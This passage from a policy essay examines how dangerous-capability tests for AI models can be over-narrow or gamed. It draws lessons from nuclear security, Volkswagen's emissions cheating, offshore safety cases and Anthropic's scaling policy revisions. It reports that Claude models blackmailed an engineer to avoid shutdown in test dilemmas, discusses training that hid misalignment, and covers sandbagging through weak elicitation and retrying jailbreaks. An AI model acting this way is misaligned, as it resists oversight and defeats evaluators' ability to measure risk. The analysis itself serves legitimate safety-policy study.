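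A plant could escape most of the physical security rule by showing that it had no "achievable target sets", meaning none that the defined attacker could destroy with the specified consequences. It could not count guards or operators when showing this. The exemption is reasonable for a reactor that cannot release much radiation. But it means the design basis threat would help decide whether a plant needed armed guards at all, as well as what they should prepare for. If the threat left out an important capability, a plant could be exempt because of that omission and have few other defences to compensate.

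### What carries over to AI testing

AI developers also have to decide which attackers they are responsible for stopping. A developer might reasonably conclude that it cannot stop a foreign intelligence service, but it should still record what that service could do with the model. GAO's recommendations would help here too. The developer could separate the people who describe the threat from those who would have to delay a release or pay for safeguards, and it could record why it excluded an attacker.

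Evaluators can also copy the 2007 rule by testing several versions of an attack, and avoid the guards' mistake by keeping some versions secret from the people who build the safeguards. They would need to update threat scenarios much faster than in the nuclear case. AI companies release new models so often that a scenario that took 21 months to revise could stay out of date through several generations of models.

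The comparison with nuclear security fails when AI evaluators try to list what they are protecting. A nuclear plant stays in one place, and its engineers know which equipment prevents a release, so they can work out the target sets and test whether attackers can reach them. A general AI model could help one person steal wages and another plan a chemical attack. The weak points are in other people's companies, banks and laboratories, and nobody has a complete list of them.

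Past attacks are also a poorer guide for AI than for nuclear plants. The NRC could estimate the size of an attacking group from known terrorist cells because a plant does not make terrorists more capable. An AI model may make attackers more capable, so evaluators have to estimate what attackers will be able to do after they get the model. The nuclear approach fits better when a company is protecting the model's weights from theft, since the company knows which computers hold the weights and controls who can access them.

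Rules for coping with damage are harder for AI developers to copy. A nuclear plant's owner can both guard the reactor and restore its cooling. In the payroll case, the best equivalent to restoring cooling would be recalling the stolen wages, which would limit the loss whichever route the outsider took. But the AI developer would have to rely on the bank to do that.

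## Can a developer pass a narrow test without becoming safer?

The guards who left their posts after counting the expected number of attackers were responding to the exercise rather than to what a real group might do. Similarly, AI developers who know what a test contains can improve their score without reducing the danger, even if they act honestly.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. The better-known version, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Strathern's wording omits Goodhart's "tends to" and is too strong, because some measures remain good after they become targets.

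For AI tests, the regularity is the link between a model's score and how much it helps attackers. Suppose evaluators ask a model for thirty English emails that trick employees into giving away their sign-in details, and the model passes if it writes no more than two convincing ones. Among models whose developers have never seen the test, those with low scores probably do help fraudsters less.

A developer could game the test to pass it without making the model safer, for example by training the model to recognise those thirty requests and refuse them while it helps with everything else. A developer acting in good faith who sees the model fail might train it to refuse any request for an English sign-in email. That makes the model safer in that one respect, but it will still write a fake request to HR.

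A developer can also pass a narrow test without becoming safer by making several versions of a model and releasing one that passes. If ten versions are equally useful to a fraudster and each has an independent 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

In practice, versions of a model also differ in how dangerous they are, so the one with the lowest score will usually be somewhat safer than the rest. Suppose a score is the sum of real danger, D, and luck, E, which are independent and follow bell curves. On average, the share of the winner's lead that comes from lower danger is var(D) / (var(D) + var(E)), where var is the variance between versions. If danger and luck vary equally, half of the lead is real, and the other half will tend to disappear on a new test.

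### How diesel cars passed in the laboratory

Car makers have had decades to adapt to a fixed test. Regulators traditionally certified a car's emissions by running the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a set pattern of speeds. Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues (2014) explain in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* that the conditions had to be narrow so that regulators could compare cars and hold them all to the same standard. Between the Euro 4 and Euro 6 standards, the EU cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars by 68%. Tighter limits and an outdated test together encouraged manufacturers to design cars that met the limit in the test but not necessarily in normal use.

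Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University measured the exhaust emissions of three diesel cars on real roads. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The university later identified the two cars with the highest emissions as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

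| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, as a multiple of the US limit | Nitrogen oxides on the road, as a multiple of the US limit |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | About 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Second Volkswagen | About 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| Third car | Not reported | At or below 1, except about 10 on a hilly route |

The team started every road test with a warm engine, which should have lowered the readings, because cold starts usually raise emissions. On a separate trip of nearly 4,000 km, the second Volkswagen averaged six times the emissions limit but met it on flat stretches with the cruise control on, so someone who had tested it only on a flat motorway would have passed it.

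In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on emissions tests. Its software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and fully controlled emissions only then.

Some difference between road and laboratory emissions is normal. Daniel Carder, one of the West Virginia researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a gap of three to four times, averaged over a trip, would not have surprised the team. But cars without Volkswagen's software often did worse than that. The UK government tested diesel cars after the scandal and found no evidence that other manufacturers used equivalent software, according to *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit programme results 2017*. Every manufacturer's cars still emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. AM-online's *All manufacturers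 breach NOx levels in real world emissions tests* (2016) reported average emissions of six times the limit, and almost 14 times the limit for a Peugeot 3008.

Other studies found gaps of a similar size. Franco and colleagues combined data on 15 cars, including the three from West Virginia, and found that emissions averaged seven times the Euro 6 limit. In most cases they could not attribute the excess to extreme driving. Emissions jumped when a car went uphill or pulled away from a standstill. Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average* describes road tests of 39 Euro 6 diesels, whose emissions ranged from one to 22 times the limit.

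These gaps could result from honest effort to pass the test, although "honest" may be too generous. An engineer can deliberately tune an engine to the test's temperatures and speeds without using software that recognises the test. Either method leaves the public with dirtier air than people would expect from the certificate.

The same laboratory test worked much better for other pollutants. Thompson and colleagues found that carbon monoxide stayed well below the limit for all three cars in every driving condition. Unburned fuel did too, except for slightly raised levels in one car on two routes. Diesel engines naturally produce little of either, so manufacturers had less to gain from controlling them only during the test. A narrow test is more trustworthy when being safe everywhere takes little more effort than passing the test.

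### How far did road tests close the gap?

From September 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass a road test as well. Traffic, weather, hills and driving style vary from trip to trip within set bounds, so a manufacturer can no longer tune a car to one known pattern of speeds.

The road limit for diesels was initially 0.168 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 0.08. *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit*, from the UK vehicle inspection agency DVSA, says lorries get a similar allowance because road tests cover a wider range of conditions and road measurements are less certain.

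The average car in Imperial's tests emitted 4.5 times the laboratory limit. The new rule allowed new types of car to emit at most 2.1 times that limit, which is less than half the tested average and removes about two-thirds of the excess. Actual emissions could be lower. The rule did not reduce emissions from diesels already on the road.

### Training Claude on cases like its test

Anthropic has run something close to a controlled experiment on what happens when a developer trains a model in good faith to do better on a particular test. Its earlier evaluations measured Claude's tendencies, rather than its dangerous abilities, by putting it in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the bad behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on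 thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well.

The first attempt reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new training answers in which the assistant explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%, then to about 1% with more of this data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

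Another kind of training used examples in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. It produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment. Both models did well on the blackmail test, so anyone who looked only at that score could not have told which one had improved more widely.

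This also happened in models that Anthropic released. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 partly on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

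The 3% figure may also be slightly too low, because the researchers tried eight instructions for generating the better answers and reported the result for the best one. Luck is unlikely to explain a fall from 15% to 3%, but it may explain some of that instruction's lead over the other seven. The separate audits are a useful check on this, provided that nobody also uses them to choose the instruction.

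### When one correct answer is not enough

Even if nobody has trained on a test, a single good score can hide failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants.

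Simple arithmetic could account for most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The result therefore isn't evidence that developers trained on similar questions, or a clear case of Goodhart's law. The researchers also built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, which makes models look less reliable than they would on a random set of easy questions.

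Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time, and each rewording gives an attacker another independent chance. Over 20 rewordings, the attacker has a 46% chance of getting at least one answer. A developer could truthfully report the 97% refusal rate even though a patient amateur could get past the safeguard.

An attacker who can keep retrying a dangerous task cares about the model's best attempt. All five top models scored 100% on Google's questions when one success in four attempts was enough. Testing a model only once on a dangerous task could therefore make it look safer than it is.

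### What Moonshot's data removal did

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, is harder to classify. Moonshot noticed during training that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the company traced this to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in its later training. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

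Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In its in-house test, each model had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in a program, given the program's source code and a short hint. The version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%.

The released model failed twice as often, which is a real reduction on this test. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Training had therefore added 57 percentage points, and removing the data reversed about a sixth of that gain.

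Moonshot's modest aim, stated in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so removing the data moved Kimi from above this rival to below it. There is no sign that Moonshot chose how much to remove with that ranking in mind. Still, a ranking on one test is weak evidence about which model would help attackers more overall.

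Moonshot removed a whole category of material rather than examples that resembled its test, so the model probably got worse at other kinds of hacking too, though the 9.5-point drop doesn't show how much worse. The test gave the model a known flaw, so it measured only the second half of route B in the payroll tree, which is using a flaw after someone has found it. Writing a fake request to HR takes no security knowledge, so the removal probably made little difference to that route.

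The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute had already measured two of these abilities separately in Kimi K3. They tested how well it could develop exploits and had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. A similar test of K3.1 Pro with and without the removed data would show whether the removal also makes a whole operation harder.

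### Has anyone tuned a model to a dangerous-capability test?

There is no well-documented case of a developer tuning a model to pass a particular test of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic came closest with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but it was trying to fix a tendency and published the shortcomings itself. This evidence does not justify accusing AI companies of cheating on tests as Volkswagen did.

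The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, though. Outsiders caught Volkswagen because they could test its cars on any road with their own instruments. AI companies write many of their own tests and often keep the questions private, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a model does worse on familiar questions than on new ones. A company that wanted a low score could also leave the model unchanged and put less effort into getting its best performance, and the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's results showed that effort can make a very large difference.

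Developers accused of training for the test can also reasonably reply that a targeted safeguard can reduce real risk if it blocks the route on which the model helps most. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting around a model's refusals.

In the payroll example, the model raised the outsider's chance on route B, the software flaw, from 4% to 20%. If the developer stopped the model from helping with software flaws, that route would fall back to 4%, and the outsider's best chance would be 10%, the same as without the model. This safeguard would remove all of the uplift on that tree, unlike an equally narrow one aimed at sign-in emails, which would remove none. But blocking help with flaws would not be enough if the model also helped with a route the developer had missed, such as the fake request to HR.

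## Should rules name the tests or state the goal?

If developers can pass a test named in the rules without making a model safer, regulators might do better to require a safe result and let developers choose the tests. When other industries tried this, some companies studied their own hazards properly, while others produced long documents that did not improve safety.

### Three ways to write the same rule

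A prescriptive rule names the measure or test that a company must carry out. A goal-based rule names the result and leaves the company to show how it will get there. A process-based rule tells the company to look for hazards, plan how to control them and follow the plan. For payroll fraud, the three might look like this:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Before release, test the model with these 30 requests for deceptive sign-in emails. |
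| Goal-based | Show that the model does not meaningfully raise an outsider's chance of diverting a company's wages. |
| Process-based | Identify the ways an outsider could use the model to divert wages, assess each one, act on the findings and keep the analysis up to date. |

Food safety is a well-established use of process-based rules, which Coglianese and Lazer call "management-based" in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). US meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes. Rules issued in 1996 require each plant to work out what could go wrong at every stage, choose the points where it can control the danger, and set its own limits there.

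A rule about results can be over-specified in the same way as the prescriptive example, by covering only one route. "The model must refuse 99% of requests for deceptive sign-in emails" names a result, but only for that route. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, from the body that advises the US government on science, therefore classifies rules both by whether they demand an action or a result and by whether they cover a single cause of the harm or the whole problem.

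The limit on diesel emissions was also a rule about results, and car makers' vehicles met it in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns against treating such rules as a cure-all. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* adds that if companies have only one realistic way to meet a standard, the standard has no advantage over a rule requiring that method.

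Rules about how companies build AI can also miss other routes to the same harm. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate by race through postcodes, which often correlate with it, so the developer could obey the ban without preventing the harm.

### When does each kind of rule work?

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the choice depends mainly on two things. If companies work in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, a regulator can find a good method and require everyone to use it. If the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a limit and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it. Process-based rules make most sense when neither condition holds, because companies know far more about their own hazards than the regulator.

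Coglianese and Crum think AI systems differ too much from one another, and change too quickly, for a fixed design or a uniform test to cover the risks. They make an exception for narrow uses such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which they think should still pass the ordinary test for brakes. They would also accept specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as a rule that a chatbot must give crisis helpline details when someone asks how to harm themselves.

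Their argument is a little weaker for the most capable models than for AI in general. Only a few companies make these models, in broadly similar ways, so a common set of tests is at least practical. But the technology changes within months, and the worst harms are too rare to count. Even for payroll fraud, which is common, a regulator would struggle to find out which thefts involved a model and which of those would have failed without it.

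An easily undervalued advantage of prescriptive rules is that people outside the company can understand them. A union official from the petrochemical industry made this point to the committee behind the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). Workers can see whether a required valve is there, but they may be unable to judge a company's analysis of its own risks.

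### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Workers had restarted a pump after maintenance, and fuel that leaked from it ignited.

Britain regulated its offshore platforms at the time through detailed prescriptive rules, some of which dated back to a 1930s regime for onshore drilling. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, explain that companies could comply without studying the particular dangers of each platform, and had little reason to do more.

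The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha the month before the disaster. The 1990 report by Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, also found the department's inspections so superficial that they were of little use as a test of safety. He recommended that the main regulations set objectives instead of prescribing solutions. He also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the department to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator.

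The government accepted this, and regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every installation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Offshore, the operator must show that it has identified everything that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". According to the National Academies, most of these safety cases are several hundred pages long. The operator needs HSE to accept its case, and it breaks the law if it then fails to do what it promised.

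People usually call the safety case regime goal-setting, but the National Academies classify it as process-based. An operator breaks the rules if its analysis was poor or it did not follow its own plan, but an accident is not in itself a violation.

Britain kept some specific requirements too. HSE's guidance calls for enough enclosed lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board, unless the operator can justify a different standard. This is a sensible way to combine the two approaches, because operators have a clear default, and those with unusual platforms can depart from it if they persuade the regulator.

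### Did platforms become safer?

Safety probably improved, although it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new rules. Acheampong and colleagues studied leaks of oil and gas, which can cause explosions, from 1995 to 2011. They found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period, after allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth.

The study has no data from before the safety case rules, so it cannot show whether leaks were already falling or would have fallen anyway as equipment improved. The downward trend was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers added the price of oil to their model. They credit both the companies and the regulator with the decline, but their results cannot separate the companies' effect from the regulator's.

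Norway adopted a similar regime before Britain did, and its figures are somewhat more encouraging. Its regulator combines several types of incident into one index of major accident risk, and by the time of the National Academies report it estimated that this risk had halved in a decade. Regulators, companies and union officials from both countries told the committee that the change had helped, but said they could not measure by how much.

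There are also reasons to doubt the goal-setting approach. Woolfson argued in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered* that the British industry used "modern goal-setting" as an excuse to resist specific targets and keep wide discretion. HSM's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme* (2025) reports that HSE inspected 13 operators between 2022 and 2024 because it had noticed that the industry's safety record was stagnating.

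The evidence is better where the harm is common. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution after US states adopted planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules. An AI-assisted attack that kills many people would be rare, more like a platform explosion than food poisoning. A regulator could go years without learning from outcomes whether its rules worked, so it would have to judge the quality of the developers' arguments.

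### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably caught fire on a hot air duct, a danger present in the design for decades.

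The Nimrod already had a safety case. The defence company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn it up between 2001 and 2005, and Haddon-Cave considered it the best chance to prevent the accident. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe, so they treated the work as a formality. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not tell the ministry how much it had left undone. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

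Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with more of the work done by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", because the name "safety case" encourages authors to start from the conclusion that the aircraft is safe.

The US offshore regulator saw a milder version of the same problem. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, it required every operator to have a safety management programme and let operators audit their own. The National Academies report that operators seemed more interested in documenting these programmes than in applying them, and often adopted a standard programme instead of writing one for their own operations. The regulator then required outside audits. It could not accredit the auditors itself, so it gave that job to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's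 trade association.

Companies can therefore turn any of the three kinds of rule into a checklist. They tick off the required tests under a prescriptive rule and the required chapters under the other two. A bad safety case can be worse than a bad test, because several hundred pages of analysis look much more convincing than one score.

### What would a safety case for an AI model look like?

The simplest kind is a capability-based case, which argues that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to help anyone cause the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for such a case in 2024, using cyberattacks as their example. For the payroll outsider, the argument would run roughly as follows:

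1. The threat scenarios cover every important route by which an outsider could divert wages with the model's help.
2. For each route, the proxy tasks are no harder than the real steps they stand for.
3. The evaluators got the best performance out of the model that an attacker could.
4. The model failed the tasks.
5. The model therefore gives the outsider no meaningful help.

A narrow threat scenario undermines the first step. If the developer left the fake request to HR off the list of routes, steps 2 to 4 can all be true of the listed routes while the conclusion is still false.

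Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the list covers every important route, and has no doubts about the other steps. If the list is complete, the model is safe in this respect. If it isn't, the reviewer has little to go on and puts the chance that the model is safe at 50%. The reviewer's overall confidence is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. More tests of the listed routes can't raise this figure, because the reviewer has already accepted those results. To raise it, the developer would have to search for missing routes, or show that every route shares a bottleneck that the outsider can't get past even with the model's help.

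A safety case requires the developer to make the claim in step 1, which a list of test results does not. Reviewers can then challenge the claim and ask for the evidence behind it. This is the main reason to prefer a safety case, but it helps only if reviewers ask for that evidence.

### What the AI laws and standards require

Lawmakers have mostly chosen process-based rules for the most capable models. None of the five sets of rules below requires a particular test, such as a named benchmark with a pass mark.

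| Law or standard | What it mainly names | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Processes, including threat scenarios and risk modelling | Which scenarios to use and how much risk to accept |
| California's SB 53 | Processes and disclosure | Capability thresholds and tests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Processes and disclosure | Capability thresholds and tests |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Processes, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The developer's own safety framework |
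| White House accord | Processes | The control standards themselves |

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the most to do with threat scenarios. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to consider four risks in every case and to look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, signatories write "appropriate" scenarios and use them to model the risk. They decide how many scenarios they need and how detailed to make them.

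The code also requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and abilities. This is a good safeguard against over-specified scenarios, because evaluators may find a route that nobody wrote down. But a developer could still write one narrow scenario for each risk and call it appropriate, and the code would do little to prevent this unless the Commission's AI Office objected. The code is also partly goal-based, since signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

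**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, assess their models against them and reduce the risks. Process-based laws don't always require firms to follow their plans. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law under which firms had to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not have to carry out those plans.

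The California law's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". If criminals directed a model step by step through an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would apparently fall outside that part of the definition, even though the harm does not depend on whether people directed the model.

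New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 contained a goal-based rule, which barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

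**Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a narrow list of threat scenarios could pass every year.

**The White House accord** is a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The companies set these standards themselves,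 and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes part of the deal as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. That description is fair for now, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. If the White House does, it should first decide what the standards must cover, or it will give legal force to whatever each company wrote.

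### What a regulator needs

Process-based rules are the right main choice for these models, but only if the regulator can tell a good argument from a bad one. When the National Academies studied HSE's offshore division, it had about 125 staff for some 320 installations. Its specialists reviewed about 100 safety cases a year, and HSE billed the operators for the time. In 2015, it carried out 135 planned inspections, which together with its investigations found more than 750 failures to comply. An AI regulator would have far fewer models to review, but each model has many more uses than an oil platform. The regulator would need experts in fraud, biology and hacking as well as AI.

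The regulator also needs access. Someone who reads only the developer's summary can't discover that the evaluators gave up early or that the tests covered only one route. HSE's inspectors can visit a platform to see whether the operator is doing what it promised. For AI, the equivalent would be to run new tests on the model, including a version without its safety training, and to read the developer's full test results.

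Outside auditors could do some of this work if the developer doesn't control what they see or choose them for being easy to please. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may do them, but the worry is justified, because QinetiQ endorsed reports it had not read.

Finally, someone has to be able to reject a weak safety case. An offshore operator needs HSE to accept its safety case, so HSE can send back a weak one while the operator still has a strong reason to improve it. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, and neither does the EU's AI Act. The Act does let the Commission demand access to a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.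 But withdrawing a model doesn't remove the copies of its weights that people have already downloaded.

A regulator with these powers could still name some tests. As in the lifeboat rule, it could publish a default set of scenarios and tests for each serious harm, which developers would have to use unless they could justify something better. Outsiders could then compare models, and a developer could not quietly skip a stage. The developer would also have to argue that the set covers the routes that matter for its own model, and the regulator could reject a payroll fraud case that left out HR.

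## How has the specificity of company frameworks changed?

The new AI laws mostly let developers choose their own scenarios and tests, which makes each company's frontier safety framework important. This is the company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group.

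Anthropic has since revised its policy at least eight times and has published reasons for most of the changes. The policy became much less specific about how Anthropic would test a model, though in places it became more specific about the attackers and abilities the company was worried about.

### What each version of Anthropic's policy fixed

The changelog that Anthropic attached to version 3.4 covers most of this history.

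| Version | What it fixed in advance | What it released | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A pass mark for autonomy tests, a testing schedule and a safety margin | Nothing, as the first version | To get a warning before a model needed stronger safeguards |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A threshold for AI research and a clearer list of attackers | Named tests, the safety margin and a set amount of effort to improve the model's score | Predefined tests "may miss emerging risks" or be too cautious |
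| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two separate AI-research thresholds and one for help to state weapons programmes | A promise to write the next level's tests early | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Which insiders security had to stop | Protection against insiders with access to the model's weights | The main threats did not depend on theft by these people |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Lists of controls for future models, and the commitment to pause | Such lists were "overly rigid", and rivals might not pause |
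| 3.1 (April 2026) | What "doubling" AI progress means | Nothing significant | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | A new threshold for novel weapons | The old wording of that threshold | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | When faster AI progress counts as crossing the threshold | Access to fully unredacted risk reports for all staff with ordinary clearance | The threshold was hard to turn into a usable test, and some information was too sensitive |

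Version 3.2, also from April 2026, changed who oversees the risk reports and left the thresholds alone.

### The numbers in version 1.0

The first policy was most specific about autonomy. Anthropic (2023) planned to test a model on tasks that a human expert could finish in two to eight hours, and listed five such tasks. They were simpler stand-ins for the model copying itself and surviving in the real world without human help. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. If it passed half the tasks, Anthropic would have to apply stronger safeguards.

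This made the test quite sensitive. A model with only a 10% chance of success on each try would pass a given task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With five such tasks and independent tries, it would have about a 77% chance of passing at least three and crossing the threshold. Anthropic wanted this sensitivity because developers can often improve a model that succeeds one time in ten.

Anthropic also promised to run its tests on a set schedule, every three months and whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute measures the computing power used in training and also counts improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the trigger at one test could then grow fourfold before the next, reaching at most two-thirds of the dangerous level.

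The safety margin can be calculated reliably only if evaluators know how much more training would make a model with a given score dangerous. Anthropic later conceded that the science was not mature enough to predict this with confidence. Outsiders can therefore check very little, even though the margin is stated precisely.

Version 1.0 was much vaguer about weapons than about autonomy. The question was whether a model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, and Anthropic was still developing the tests with outside experts. It did describe a sensible order of work, in which experts would first identify the actors and attacks, then the abilities that would make those attacks more likely, and only then write tests. The contrast some people draw between a precise first version and vague later ones therefore holds for autonomy but not for weapons.

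### The "yellow line" dispute

The five autonomy tasks soon led to an argument about what Anthropic had promised. In its evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, the company called the 50% pass mark a "yellow line". A critic objected online that version 1.0 had made this score the threshold itself, and that Anthropic had therefore turned a limit into a warning. An Anthropic employee replied that only the wording differed. The employee said staff used "yellow line" for the score at which they could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and that reaching it would trigger the safeguards.

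Version 1.0 gives some support to both sides. Its main text defines the ability by a 50% success rate on "the tasks listed" in an appendix, but the appendix calls the five tasks "placeholders", describes the tests as warning signs and says the tasks will almost certainly change. Another reader pointed to the appendix and concluded that the threshold covered a general kind of task, with the five as examples. The critic then withdrew the accusation.

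That reader still thought Anthropic had done something wrong, either because the five tasks made a poor warning test or because Anthropic had come to think they were too easy and had not said so in its report.

Anthropic also replaced the placeholder tasks in a later round of evaluations without first revising the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists this on its policy updates page among the times it did not follow its rules to the letter. Anthropic believes the new tests gave stronger evidence, which is plausible, since it had called the old ones placeholders from the start.

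Both sides had a reasonable concern. If the five tasks are the threshold, outsiders can check whether a model has crossed it, but the company must keep the tasks even if they turn out to be bad tests. If the tasks are only evidence, the company can improve them, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has improved a test or changed the threshold. A company could avoid much of this problem by running the old and new tests side by side once and publishing both results.

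### From named tests to an argument

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced tests specified in advance with an affirmative case, an argument that a model is far enough below each capability threshold. This resembles the safety case used on oil platforms. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed so often that asking its board to approve them in advance was impractical.

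Anthropic had also struggled to keep to the old schedule. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one domain, its evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic said the three-month schedule led teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and it extended the interval to six months. A fixed deadline can have that effect, but Anthropic had a reason to blame the rule because it was explaining its own lapses.

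Under version 2.2, which kept the affirmative case, Anthropic had to do four things:

1. Map the most likely and most serious threat models, and show that no untested one carried substantial risk.
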